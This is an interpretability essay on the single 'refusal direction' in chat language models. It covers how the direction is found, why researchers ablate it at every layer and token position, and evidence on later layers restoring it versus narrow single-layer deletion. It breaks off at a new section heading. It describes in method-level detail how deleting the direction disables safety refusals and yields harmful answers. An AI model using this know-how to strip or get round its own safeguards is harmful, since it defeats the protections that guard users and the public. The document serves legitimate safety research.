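# Why the refusal direction is ablated at every layer and token position

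## The refusal direction and how it is removed

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests because developers fine-tune them, after the main training run, to follow instructions but turn down harmful ones. How a model carries out a refusal internally was poorly understood until *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced much of it to one direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

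Researchers who repeat this test usually remove the direction at every layer and every token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). The common justification is that if the direction were removed only once, later parts of the model would restore it. This claim about how the model computes refusal may be wrong.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers use it to pass information to one another. Each token position has its own stream, with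 hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer holds two kinds of component, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Components "read" the stream, meaning that they take it as input, and "write" to it, meaning that they add their output to it. For the stream x at position i, one layer makes two updates:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

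The attention heads go first, and the MLP then works on the result. Since both steps are additions, the whole stack unrolls into a single sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use as the starting point for analysing what each component contributes:

xᵢ after the last layer = token embedding + all attention outputs at i + all MLP outputs at i

The embedding is the vector the token starts with. The equations leave out layer normalization, a rescaling that the model also applies. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, this rescaling mostly just reweights the contributions, so treating them as a sum is still accurate enough for reasoning about the model.

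The MLP update takes only x̃ᵢ as input, so it works on each position separately, as does normalization. The attention update also takes in the streams of earlier positions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracking how data flows through applications built on language models, concludes that attention is therefore the only operation in an ordinary transformer that carries information from one token position to another. Some hybrid models also contain state-space layers, which provide a second route.

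Elhage and colleagues also note that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them actively removes it. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading part of the stream and writing its negative back.

### Finding the direction

A direction in the residual stream is a vector r, normally scaled to length one. The projection of an activation x on r, written r·x, measures how strongly x points in that direction. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture makes the individual entries of the stream special. A model can therefore store a piece of information along any direction in the space, including one that combines many entries.

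Arditi and colleagues first tried to find the particular attention heads and neurons that produce refusal, according to their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. This gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They then moved to a more abstract level and asked whether many different harmful prompts all produce one common feature in the residual stream, which in turn puts the model into a refusing mode.

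Their method for finding the feature is called difference in means, and it is about as simple as a method can be. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and on a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and a chosen token position near the end of the prompt. Then average each set and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

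This gives a candidate vector for every layer. The researchers tested the candidates on a separate set of harmful instructions and kept the one that worked best. They then used that one vector throughout the network, including at layers far from where they had found it. For the preview, they chose the vector only by how well deleting it stopped refusals, without checking whether adding it would cause them. This makes the addition experiment a fairer test than if they had also selected for that effect.

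### Deleting it and adding it

Directional ablation removes from an activation the part that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. For r of length one the formula is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let the activation be x = (2, 1). The projection of x on r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of x along r is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of x′ on r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both entries of the vector have changed, but the component perpendicular to r has not. Ablation has no effect on an activation whose projection on r is already zero, so repeating it immediately would change nothing.

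Activation addition goes the other way:

x′ = x + r

Here r keeps the full length it had after the subtraction of means, because that length measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts typically lie. In the toy example, adding twice the unit vector to (0.8, −0.6) restores (2, 1). Addition does not always undo ablation, though, because it moves every activation by the same fixed step, while ablation removes whatever amount brings each activation's component along the direction to zero.

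### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues ran both operations on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested the deletion on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. The refusal score records whether a reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score records whether a separate model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, classifies the reply as containing harmful content. The safety score is needed as well because a model can stop using refusal phrases and still produce nothing harmful, for instance by writing nonsense.

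On Llama-3 8B, one of the 13 models, ablating the direction reduced the share of refusals from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of replies judged safe from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14 of the 100 replies therefore neither contained a refusal phrase nor were classified as unsafe, so a model that stops refusing does not always comply. Still, a drop this large from deleting one direction out of thousands is unlikely to be the result of general damage. Editing the weights so that no component can write along r (weight orthogonalization) has the same effect, with little loss on most standard benchmarks.

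The models also began to refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction set, when the vector was added at the layer it came from, at all token positions. Asked for a list of five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing one would be unethical and potentially harmful.

A July 2026 replication, *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, measured this effect on a related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the author added the direction, the model refused 99 of 100 harmless prompts, all except a request for the first line of a story. Before the addition, the phrase list had flagged 15 replies to the same prompts as refusals, but the author read them and found that none was. In most of them, the model was pointing out that the prompt had left something out, in words that happened to match the list. Such errors are too small to cast doubt on a fall from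 0.95 to 0.01, but they would matter when comparing two ways of deleting the direction that differ by a few points.

The preview post warned that the result might not hold for later models with different training, and it fails for at least one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, deleting the direction found at the end of the prompt turned only 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers. So the finding that "refusal is mediated by a single direction" is impressively uniform within a particular group of chat models, but it does not apply to all transformers.

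### What the direction stands for

No one has shown that the "refusal direction" represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues say in the paper that the meaning of their directions is unclear. In the preview, they say they use the name for convenience, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that people have a name for.

The problem is partly how the direction is found. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in at least two ways: they are harmful, and the model is about to refuse them. A difference in means picks up both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers evidence that the model represents the two separately. The paper constructs one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. On Llama 3, either one could make the model refuse harmless instructions, up to 94 percent of them with the harmfulness direction and all of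 them with the refusal direction. That test alone would not distinguish the two directions, but they pushed the model's behaviour in opposite ways on a prompting task designed to separate them, so making a model refuse is weak evidence about what a direction represents.

Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusal without being the model's only or complete representation of it. Other structures in the same residual stream may have the same influence, and studying this direction alone would not reveal them. It is safest to treat "refusal direction" as a functional label for a direction whose strength affects whether the model refuses.

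### One layer in, every layer out

In their 2024 experiments, Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at only one layer but deleted it at every layer. They deleted it twice per layer, first from the residual stream entering the layer and again between the attention heads and the MLP. In a model with 32 layers, that comes to 64 deletions at every token position.

Adding a vector and deleting a direction might need different treatment because each layer adds to a running total. A vector added at layer 12 stays in the total, so every later layer works with it. Deleting a direction at layer 12 removes only what earlier components have written along it, and later components can write it back. Suppose that in the toy example a later component adds (0.5, 0.5) to the cleaned vector (0.8, −0.6). The new vector is (1.3, −0.1), and its projection on r is 0.7, about a third of the original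 strength. This return of the direction is called reconstruction, whatever its cause.

But the arithmetic shows only that reconstruction is possible, not that later components in a real model write along r after it has been deleted, or that the model would still act on the direction if it came back so late. The reason for deleting it everywhere doesn't depend on either assumption. According to the preview, doing so prevents the model from ever representing the direction. This is a sound reason for an experimenter who wants to know whether the direction matters at all, but it leaves open how much of the deletion was necessary.

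In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the vector at a single layer, which is activation addition with the sign reversed, stopped refusals about as well as deletion at every layer. This result is only weak evidence that deletion at one layer would also work, because a fixed subtraction can overshoot. For example, subtracting 3r from (2, 1) changes the projection from 2 to −1, and the later write of 0.7 raises it only to −0.3. A subtraction may therefore still work after a partial reconstruction that would undo a deletion.

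Researchers have given three accounts of what happens after the direction is deleted at one layer. The first is that later layers restore it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for deleting its own direction at all 80 layers of a model. The second is that deleting the direction at a few middle layers is enough, because the model hardly uses it anywhere else. The 2024 authors later raised this possibility themselves. The third, which the July 2026 replication favours, is that the model represents refusal in many places at once, so no single layer is necessary for it.

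## The view that later layers restore the direction

Later layers can restore the refusal direction after a single deletion, because that deletion does not remove what later components write. How much they write along the direction has to be measured, and in the clearest experiments, researchers deleted something other than refusal.

### The algebra of one deletion

Number a model's attention and MLP blocks from 1 to n in the order in which they run, and let wₖ be the vector that block k adds to the stream at some token position. Deleting r after block m sets the projection of the stream on r to zero. The remaining blocks then add their outputs to the cleaned vector, so the stream at the end of the stack, x′ₙ, has the projection

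r·x′ₙ = r·w′ₘ₊₁ + … + r·w′ₙ

The primes mark the run that contains the deletion. Because the deletion removes everything earlier blocks wrote along the direction, the direction's later strength is the sum of what the later blocks write along it.

The later blocks read a changed stream, so they may write something different from what they would have written otherwise. Each term splits into two parts:

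r·w′ₖ = r·wₖ + (r·w′ₖ − r·wₖ)

The first part is what block k writes along r in an ordinary run, and the second is the change that the deletion causes. If the first parts add up to a large amount, the direction returns even if no component reacts to its loss. If the second parts add up to a positive number, later components are compensating for the loss, an effect also called self-repair that researchers have measured after other kinds of ablation. The second sum can also be negative, for example when a block that amplifies its input along r writes less after the deletion. Less of the direction then returns than the first sum alone would predict.

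Later blocks can write the direction again only if the residual stream still contains the information needed to compute it, and it probably does. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and deleting one direction leaves the other 8,191 unchanged. If the prompt asks for help with a fraud, most of what the model has computed about the fraud is still there.

Arditi and colleagues traced part of this computation in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They projected each component's output at the last token onto the refusal direction and identified the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along it. On harmful prompts, these heads attended mainly to the instruction tokens. Removing the direction at an earlier layer would not remove the instruction, so the heads would still receive nearly the same input.

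The same paper reports that all four base models the researchers checked, which had no training to refuse, also express the direction on harmful prompts and hardly at all on harmless ones. Writing along the direction thus seems to be part of how a model processes harmful text in general. If the direction returns after a deletion, the cause need not be a mechanism that preserves refusal.

### A five-layer example

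Suppose a model has five layers, which write 0, 1, 3, 2 and 0 units along r. Layer 5 makes the model refuse if the total so far is 4 units or more. In an ordinary run the total is 6, so the model refuses.

Deleting the direction after layer 2 removes only 1 unit. Layers 3 and 4 then write their usual 5 units, and the model still refuses. Deleting it after layer 3 removes 4 units and leaves only the 2 that layer 4 adds, so the model complies. Deleting it after layer 5 is too late, because layer 5 has already read all 6 units.

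No layer in this model reacts to a deletion. In a modified version, layer 4 writes its usual 2 units plus half of whatever is missing from the 4 units it normally receives. After a deletion at layer 3, all 4 are missing, so layer 4 writes 2 + 2 = 4 units, and the model refuses.

| Deletion | Layer 5 reads | Result | Layer 5 reads if layer 4 compensates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Refuses | 6 | Refuses |
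| After layer 1 | 6 | Refuses | 6 | Refuses |
| After layer 2 | 5 | Refuses | 5.5 | Refuses |
| After layer 3 | 2 | Complies | 4 | Refuses |
| After layer 4 | 0 | Complies | 0 | Complies |
| After layer 5 | 6 | Refuses | 6 | Refuses |
| After every layer | 0 | Complies | 0 | Complies |

A researcher cannot tell from the replies alone whether a model compensates. A model whose layer 4 always wrote 4 units would also refuse after a deletion at layer 3, without compensating. The researcher has to measure how much layer 4 writes with and without the deletion. The amount rises from 2 to 4 units in the compensating model and stays at 4 in the other.

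The best argument for deleting the direction everywhere is that nobody knows these numbers for a real model in advance. A researcher who deleted it only after layer 2 and saw the model still refuse might conclude that the direction has nothing to do with refusal, which would be wrong in this example. Deleting it after every layer removes r from layer 5's input in both versions of the model, so a model that still refuses must be relying on something else.

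But this argument relies on our not knowing where the direction matters. It gives no reason to think that deleting the direction at one well-chosen layer would fail, and in the example without compensation, deleting it after either layer 3 or layer 4 succeeds.

### Part-of-speech information in BERT

Evidence that models rebuild deleted information predates the work on refusal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020, *Amnesic Probing*) found it in BERT, a twelve-layer language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. One of the properties they deleted was part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

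Their deletion was much more thorough than removing one direction. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the part of speech from the activations, and removed the directions it used. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common part of speech. In BERT's final layer, this removed 264 of the 768 directions. To test whether the model recovered the deleted information, they made the deletion at one layer, let the rest of the model run, and trained new probes on every later layer.

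Most of the information came back after early deletions. When the researchers removed it at one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points below their normal accuracy. Removing it at a later layer lowered their accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points. This fits the algebra, since a late deletion leaves fewer layers to write the information again. The recovery is also why a later technique, concept scrubbing, erases a property at every layer.

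But the trend reversed when the researchers masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. After removal at layer 2, the later probes reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that a visible word's identity survives the deletion in other directions, and later layers can work out the tag from it again. They can't do this when the word is masked. That still does not explain why the later layers failed to recover the tag from the neighbouring words, which is where a masked word's tag comes from when nothing is removed.

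Removing part-of-speech information from BERT tended to harm its predictions most where later layers could not restore that information. When the words were visible, removal did the most harm at layer 11, where accuracy in predicting the word fell by 41 points. When the words were masked, it did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12.

Two features of the method make the result hard to carry over to refusal. First, it removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers may have converted information stored in another form into one that a probe can find. Elazar and colleagues suspect something similar, because accuracy at a later layer was occasionally higher after the removal than before. Second, a new probe can detect part of speech along any direction, so the experiment shows that the information returned, but not whether it returned along the deleted directions.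 The usual refusal experiment deletes one fixed direction at every layer and token position, and information about harm could return along a different one.

### A direction and an interaction that grew back

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, September 2026) tracked what happens to a direction after it is removed from the stream of Phi-2, a 32-layer model. The direction was that of the model's average activation over ordinary text, which is present in the stream on nearly every input. Tuomi removed it once, at layer 6, and measured the cosine similarity between the stream and the direction at later layers (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). The similarity was 0.16 below normal at layers 10 and 14, 0.10 below at layer 18, and back to normal somewhere between layers 26 and 30. Recovery was slower when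 the direction was removed at a deeper layer.

The direction appears to return because later layers add to it as they normally do. Up to layer 27 in Phi-2, the average output of every attention block and every MLP points at least slightly along this direction, so it builds up whether or not it was removed earlier. The first sum in the algebra is enough to explain the return.

Tuomi also compared removing the direction at one layer with removing it at many, using KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Removing it at all the measured layers from 6 upwards gave a divergence of 4.38, against 0.52 for layer 10 alone. Tuomi describes this as a factor of 8.4, but removal at layer 6 alone gave 1.43, and the factor relative to that is only about three. Removal at a single layer still understated how much the model depended on the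 direction, which is the main worry that motivates deleting the refusal direction everywhere.

However, the average direction is close to a best case for restoration. Phi-2 writes it on almost any text, and 41 to 47 percent of it comes from fixed bias parameters, which the model adds whatever the prompt. Deleting a direction from the stream does not change those parameters. The refusal direction, by contrast, is strong on some prompts and weak on others, and perhaps only some layers write it.

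The other 2026 result concerns merged models, which engineers make by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different tasks and adding both sets of weight changes to the original. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured how far the merged model's activations differ from what the two changes would produce if their effects simply added up. The difference is a vector, the interaction term:

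I = (activation with both changes) − (with the first only) − (with the second only) + (with neither)

Zhu erased this term from the merged model at one depth and measured how much of it was present at the end of the network. Zhu predicted beforehand that after erasure at depth 8, between 30 and 95 percent of the term's original length would return. The experiment showed that 99 percent returned, in almost exactly the original direction.

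| Depth of erasure | Length of the term at the end, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |

Erasing the term at depths 3 and 8 had almost no effect on the merged model's output. Erasing it at depths 20 and 25 did change the output, and for one pair of tasks, erasure at depth 25 removed 56 percent of the interaction's effect. Between depths 8 and 20, the regrown length differed much less than the effect of erasure did, so erasing a term can still change the output even if the term returns to 84 percent of its length.

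Zhu concludes that the network keeps recomputing the term from the separate effects of the two fine-tunings, which the erasure leaves intact, rather than storing it. A control experiment found no effect that counteracted this particular deletion, and the altered activations as a whole never returned to their original trajectory. Zhu therefore distinguishes the regrowth from self-repair. The parallel with refusal is again loose, because the interaction term is a different vector for every prompt, whereas a refusal experiment deletes the same direction each time.

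The study also shows why repeated deletion is useful. Some merged models perform very badly, and the interaction term was a plausible cause. If erasing the term once at an early layer had failed to repair them, that would have been weak evidence against this explanation, because the term grows back. Zhu erased it near the output, and also persistently and at every token position. The models still performed as badly as before, so the term accompanies the failure but does not cause it.

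### How the claim became standard

*From Behavior to Mechanism* deleted a direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B on the grounds that ablation at one layer "lets later layers rewrite the component". It cites Arditi and colleagues for this claim, but their 2024 paper never tests directional ablation at a single layer, in either the main text or the appendices. The only one-layer interventions in that paper are adding the vector and subtracting it.

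Arditi and colleagues give the same reason there as in their preview, that the model can then never represent the direction, and do not mention later layers restoring it. A reader may infer restoration because, if keeping the direction out requires deleting it everywhere, a smaller deletion presumably lets it back in. This is a reasonable guess given the algebra, but citing the paper for it implies that the paper reports it as a result.

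*From Behavior to Mechanism* also does not test ablating its direction only at layer 40, the layer it came from. The direction affects how often the model asks a clarifying question when it could have answered. Ablating it at all 80 layers reduced the number of such replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the prompts, and from 23 to 5 on the other. To induce the behaviour, the paper adds the direction at layer 40 alone.

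*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) follows the 2024 paper in ablating the direction at every layer and token position, but its description of the method does not explain why. It also treats the ablation as interchangeable with weight orthogonalization. This may have helped keep the practice going, because the proof that the two are equivalent assumes a deletion after every earlier write to the residual stream. The proof does not cover deleting the direction at only one layer.

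### Whether the refusal direction itself returns

A simple, direct test would be to delete the refusal direction after one layer, measure its strength at every later layer, and compare the result with an intact run. Recording each component's output in both runs would show whether later components write the direction as they normally do or change their output to compensate for the deletion. Arditi and colleagues did only the intact run, on Qwen 1.8B. They measured how closely the residual stream at the last token aligned with the direction at each layer, and found strong alignment on harmful prompts.

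A later paper, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT into components associated with different kinds of prompt and ablates them at different layers. Ablating the component for harmful prompts had almost no effect on refusal at layer 9 but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. Restoration could explain this result if the model wrote the component again after layer 9. But the model may also have written hardly any of it by layer 9, leaving little to delete. In the five-layer example, the model refuses after a deletion at either layer 1 or layer 2, but only the deletion at layer 2 removes anything. Measuring the component's strength at layer 9 just before the ablation would help decide between the two explanations.

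Two results in the 2024 paper count against a strong form of the restoration view. The first involves a string of nonsense text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when it follows a harmful request. The eight heads that normally write most strongly along the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, and wrote far less along the direction. The direction then stayed about as weak as on harmless prompts, so no other component made up for the loss. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the string for its success in preventing refusal, which would have ruled out any string the model could compensate for.

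The second is the one-layer subtraction. On Llama-3 8B, subtracting the vector at layer 12 of 32 came within 0.01 of ablation at every layer on both the refusal score and the safety score. Overshooting is a limited explanation for this. The vector is a difference in means, so subtracting it at the layer and token position where the researchers measured it moves the average harmful prompt exactly to the harmless average. Any overshoot would have to come from individual prompts or from other token positions, where harmful and harmless prompts may differ less. About 20 layers ran after the subtraction, and they did not bring refusal back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* cites the paper that reports this result as support for the claim that later layers restore the direction, but of the paper's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with that claim.

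## The view that a few middle layers are enough

A reader of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* asked why the researchers had added the direction at one layer but deleted it at every layer. Arditi replied that deleting it everywhere was simpler and let them attribute any change in behaviour to the direction. He also said that deleting it at only two or three middle layers can work just as well, which suggests that the model reads the direction in one small region.

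On this view, deleting the direction at every layer is mostly a precaution against choosing the wrong layers. If deleting it at three layers stops a model from refusing, that also shows that refusal depends on the direction.

### The sweep on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi's evidence comes from Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. He deleted the direction from layer l onward and measured how often the model refused harmful prompts. He started with l at the first layer, which is the usual deletion at every layer, and repeated the test with l one layer higher each time.

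Deleting the refusal direction starting at about layer 14 worked nearly as well as starting at the first layer. Starting after about layer 17 hardly reduced refusal. Arditi and colleagues then deleted the direction only at layers 14 to 17, and this was roughly as effective as deleting it everywhere. They had taken the direction from layer 15.

The sweep shows how late the deletion can start, but it alone would not have established that a few layers are enough. In each run the deletion continues to the end of the network, so the sweep doesn't test whether later layers would restore the direction if the deletion stopped earlier.

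The run on layers 14 to 17 tests this view, because about six later layers can write along the direction again. The model still mostly stopped refusing. Either the later layers wrote little along the direction, or what they wrote had little effect on refusal. Measuring the direction's strength after layer 17 would show which.

### Why two deletions can work when either one fails

This view is compatible with restoration, in which later layers write the direction back after it is deleted. As in the original five-layer example, a deletion can come too early, before the direction is written back, or too late, after the model has read it. If the model reads the direction at more than one layer, there may be no single layer where deleting it is enough.

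Changing the five-layer example shows this. The layers now write 0, 1, 3, 4 and 0 units along r, and layers 4 and 5 can each make the model refuse if they read 4 units or more. They cause refusal by writing along other directions, which deleting r does not affect.

| Deletion | Layer 4 reads | Layer 5 reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | Refuses |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
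| After layer 4 | 4 | 0 | Refuses |
| After layers 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| After layers 1 to 3 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| After layers 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | Refuses |
| After layers 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

Deleting the direction after layer 3 stops layer 4 from triggering refusal, but layer 4 writes 4 new units, which layer 5 reads. Deleting it after layer 4 removes those units, but layer 4 has already read the original 4 units. Both deletions are needed to stop the model from refusing. No layer in this model compensates for the deletions, and those at layers 1, 2 and 5 are unnecessary.

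In this model, deleting the direction at any single layer has no effect on refusal, so a researcher who tested each layer separately might conclude that the direction is irrelevant. Deleting it at every layer would show that it matters, but not that deleting it at two layers is enough.

### Sweeps from the first layer and moving windows

Layers 4 and 5 both read the direction here, so a single deletion after layer 3 isn't enough. Arditi's kind of sweep, used alone, would mislead a researcher into thinking it was. In that sweep, each deletion continues to the last layer. It succeeds if it starts after layer 3 or earlier and fails if it starts after layer 4, which makes layer 4 look like the only layer that reads the direction.

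The opposite sweep would show this. It deletes the direction from the first layer up to an end point and moves that end point upward. In the example, the deletion fails until the end point reaches layer 4. Since the other sweep gives layer 3 as the latest start that works, the two together identify layers 3 to 4 as the right window.

In a real model, the results of the two sweeps might not combine so neatly. Several layers might each contribute a little to refusal, with no fixed threshold at any of them, or later layers might write something different after a deletion. So the researcher would still have to test the window directly, as Arditi did.

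The sweep from the first layer is also close to a test of single layers. If later layers do not react to a deletion, the direction returns just as strongly after one deletion at the end point as after deletions at every layer up to it. The two tests can then give different results only if the model also uses the direction before the end point.

A third method moves a window of fixed width through the network. In the example, a window of one layer never works, a window of two works only at layers 3 and 4, and a window of three works at layers 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The width therefore affects where refusal appears to be, and a wider window locates it less precisely.

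Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared windows of layers with single layers using a related method, activation patching. This method runs a model on an altered prompt and restores some of its original activations to see which ones bring back the original answer. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, which was not trained to refuse, while it recalled facts. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the largest effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer in the window alone.

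They suggest two reasons. Patching several layers at once may block altered information that would otherwise flow between them, and the layers may together do something that none of them can do alone. Both reasons could apply to deletion. In the example, the effects of the two single deletions sum to zero, while deleting both stops refusal completely. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the whole window. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which moves windows of two and four layers through models that read bar charts, likewise warns that a larger effect does not show that every layer in the window does the same thing. Arditi's result therefore does not show that all four layers from 14 to 17 read the refusal direction.

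### How wide the window has to be

A reader who tried the same thing on models from the Qwen1 and Qwen2.5 families needed a wider window. Deleting the direction at one to three layers had minimal effect. The effect grew with the number of layers and became comparable to deletion everywhere only at seven or more. The reader had centred each window on the layer the direction came from and wondered whether a different choice of layers explained the disagreement.

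The two results may be closer than they look. Arditi wrote of two or three layers, but the window he described on Qwen 1.8B has four. A window centred on the source layer can also be wider than the region it needs to cover, because it must grow on both sides even if the model reads the direction mainly on one side. A commenter in the same discussion reports that directions taken from different token positions come from different layers, and that deleting each one around its own source layer works. The best window may therefore depend on the direction as well as the model.

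These are informal results from a comment thread. Arditi's model is small, and the reader warned that the finding might not hold outside the Qwen families. The results make it plausible that ablating the direction in part of a network is enough, but they are poor evidence for any particular number of layers.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, deleted one direction from only the middle layers of larger models, from 45 to 70 percent of the way through. This brought refusals close to zero on Gemma-2-9B, but reduced them only from 97 to 85 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96 to 92 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B.

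The narrow band may not have caused the two failures, because Nakamura deleted a different direction. It came from comparing each chat model with its base model, and its average cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction was only 0.34 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. Without a run that deletes the same direction at every layer, it is unclear whether the band was too narrow or the direction was wrong. The Gemma result is easier to interpret because deleting the direction at a quarter of the layers was enough, and whatever the remaining layers wrote did not bring refusal back.

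### What deletion at a single layer does

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports the test the 2024 paper left out, though on models that take spoken requests. Foo and Lee's main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, has 28 layers. They computed a separate direction for each layer they tested and removed it at that layer alone, at every token position. They then rescaled the activation to its original length.

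This test measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", compared with a compliant one, such as "Sure". It did not score whole replies. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. On harmful requests it averaged 6.85 before any deletion, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 900 to 1 in favour of refusal.

| Layer of the deletion | Change in the margin |
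|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 |
| 14 | −2.51 |
| 16 | −7.10 |
| 17 | −9.19 |
| 20 | −5.43 |

Deleting the refusal direction at layer 16 alone brought the average margin slightly below zero, while deleting random directions changed it by at most 0.02 at any layer. This is good evidence that deleting the refusal direction at one well-chosen layer can remove a model's initial lean towards refusal. Part of the effect may come from the wording of the prompts, since the harmless ones came from templates. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the change at layer 16 shrank to −1.79 but was still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

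The effect faded slowly after its peak and was still about half its maximum at layer 26. This seems to conflict with Arditi's finding that late deletions do little, but both results could hold. Half the maximum is about 4.6, which would reduce the margin from 6.85 to roughly 2.3. Refusal words would still be about ten times as likely as compliant ones, so a test that only counts refusals could show almost no change.

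Foo and Lee also deleted the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, which changed the margin by −6.01. Layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this result doesn't show that layers 8 to 14 matter. A change in the margin also does not guarantee a change in the reply. Deletion at one layer turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, although the two models' margins moved by similar amounts.

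Other effects in late layers are harder to explain if only a few middle layers matter. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ablating the harmful-prompt component at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-IT also changed the phrasing of the remaining refusals from first-person statements to impersonal warnings about the request. The paper suggests that late layers use the component to control the form of a refusal. A component for another category of prompt had a roughly constant effect from layer 9 to layer 31. Even if a few layers determine whether this model refuses some requests, the model seems to use the direction in other layers too.

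### Subtracting more than the whole component

A single-layer intervention can also succeed by removing more of the direction than is present. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the usual subtraction by a strength α:

x′ = x − α r(r·x)

If the projection was p, it becomes (1 − α)p. A strength of 1 is ordinary ablation, and a strength of 2 reverses the projection's sign. If later layers then write W units along r, the total is

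(1 − α)p + W

When α is above 1 and p is positive, the first term is negative and cancels some of the later writing. In the model where layers 4 and 5 both read the direction, p after layer 3 is 4 and W is 4. Ordinary ablation, with α equal to 1, leaves layer 5 with 4 units, which is just enough for refusal. Any higher α leaves it with less, so a single ablation prevents refusal, as two ordinary ablations would.

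The required strength depends on the layer. In the original five-layer example, p is 1 after layer 2 and later layers write 5 units, so the strength must exceed 2 to bring the total below the threshold of 4. After layer 3, p is 4 and later layers write only 2 units, so any strength above one half is enough. After layer 1, p is 0, so no strength works.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a similar pattern in how language models respond to politically sensitive questions. The experiments apparently intervened on one layer at a time, since Frank counts 180 conditions for one model (12 layers × 3 kinds of direction × 5 strengths). The intervention worked best in the middle layers, needed to be stronger in early layers, and had less effect in late ones. Frank infers that early layers detect the topic, middle layers use it to shape the response, and the response is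 settled by the late layers.

The arithmetic also suggests that the early-layer results could arise because little of the direction is present there and later layers add much of it. Every strength in that sweep was at least twice that of an exact deletion, so its successes do not show that deleting the direction once would have been enough. A follow-up on separate prompts adds little evidence because the model refused none of them even without the intervention. Frank's direction also represents political sensitivity, so the results are only loosely comparable to refusals of harmful requests.

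Subtracting too much can also damage the model. At the highest strength Frank tried, the model's text became less coherent. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the direction at one layer made the model worse at predicting harmless text than full ablation did, probably because subtraction also shifted activations that contain little of the direction.

The single-layer results that use exact deletion, such as those of Foo and Lee, therefore best support Arditi's view. The July 2026 replication, *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, instead deletes at every layer except one and reaches a different conclusion about where refusal is held.

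## The view that refusal is held in many layers and directions

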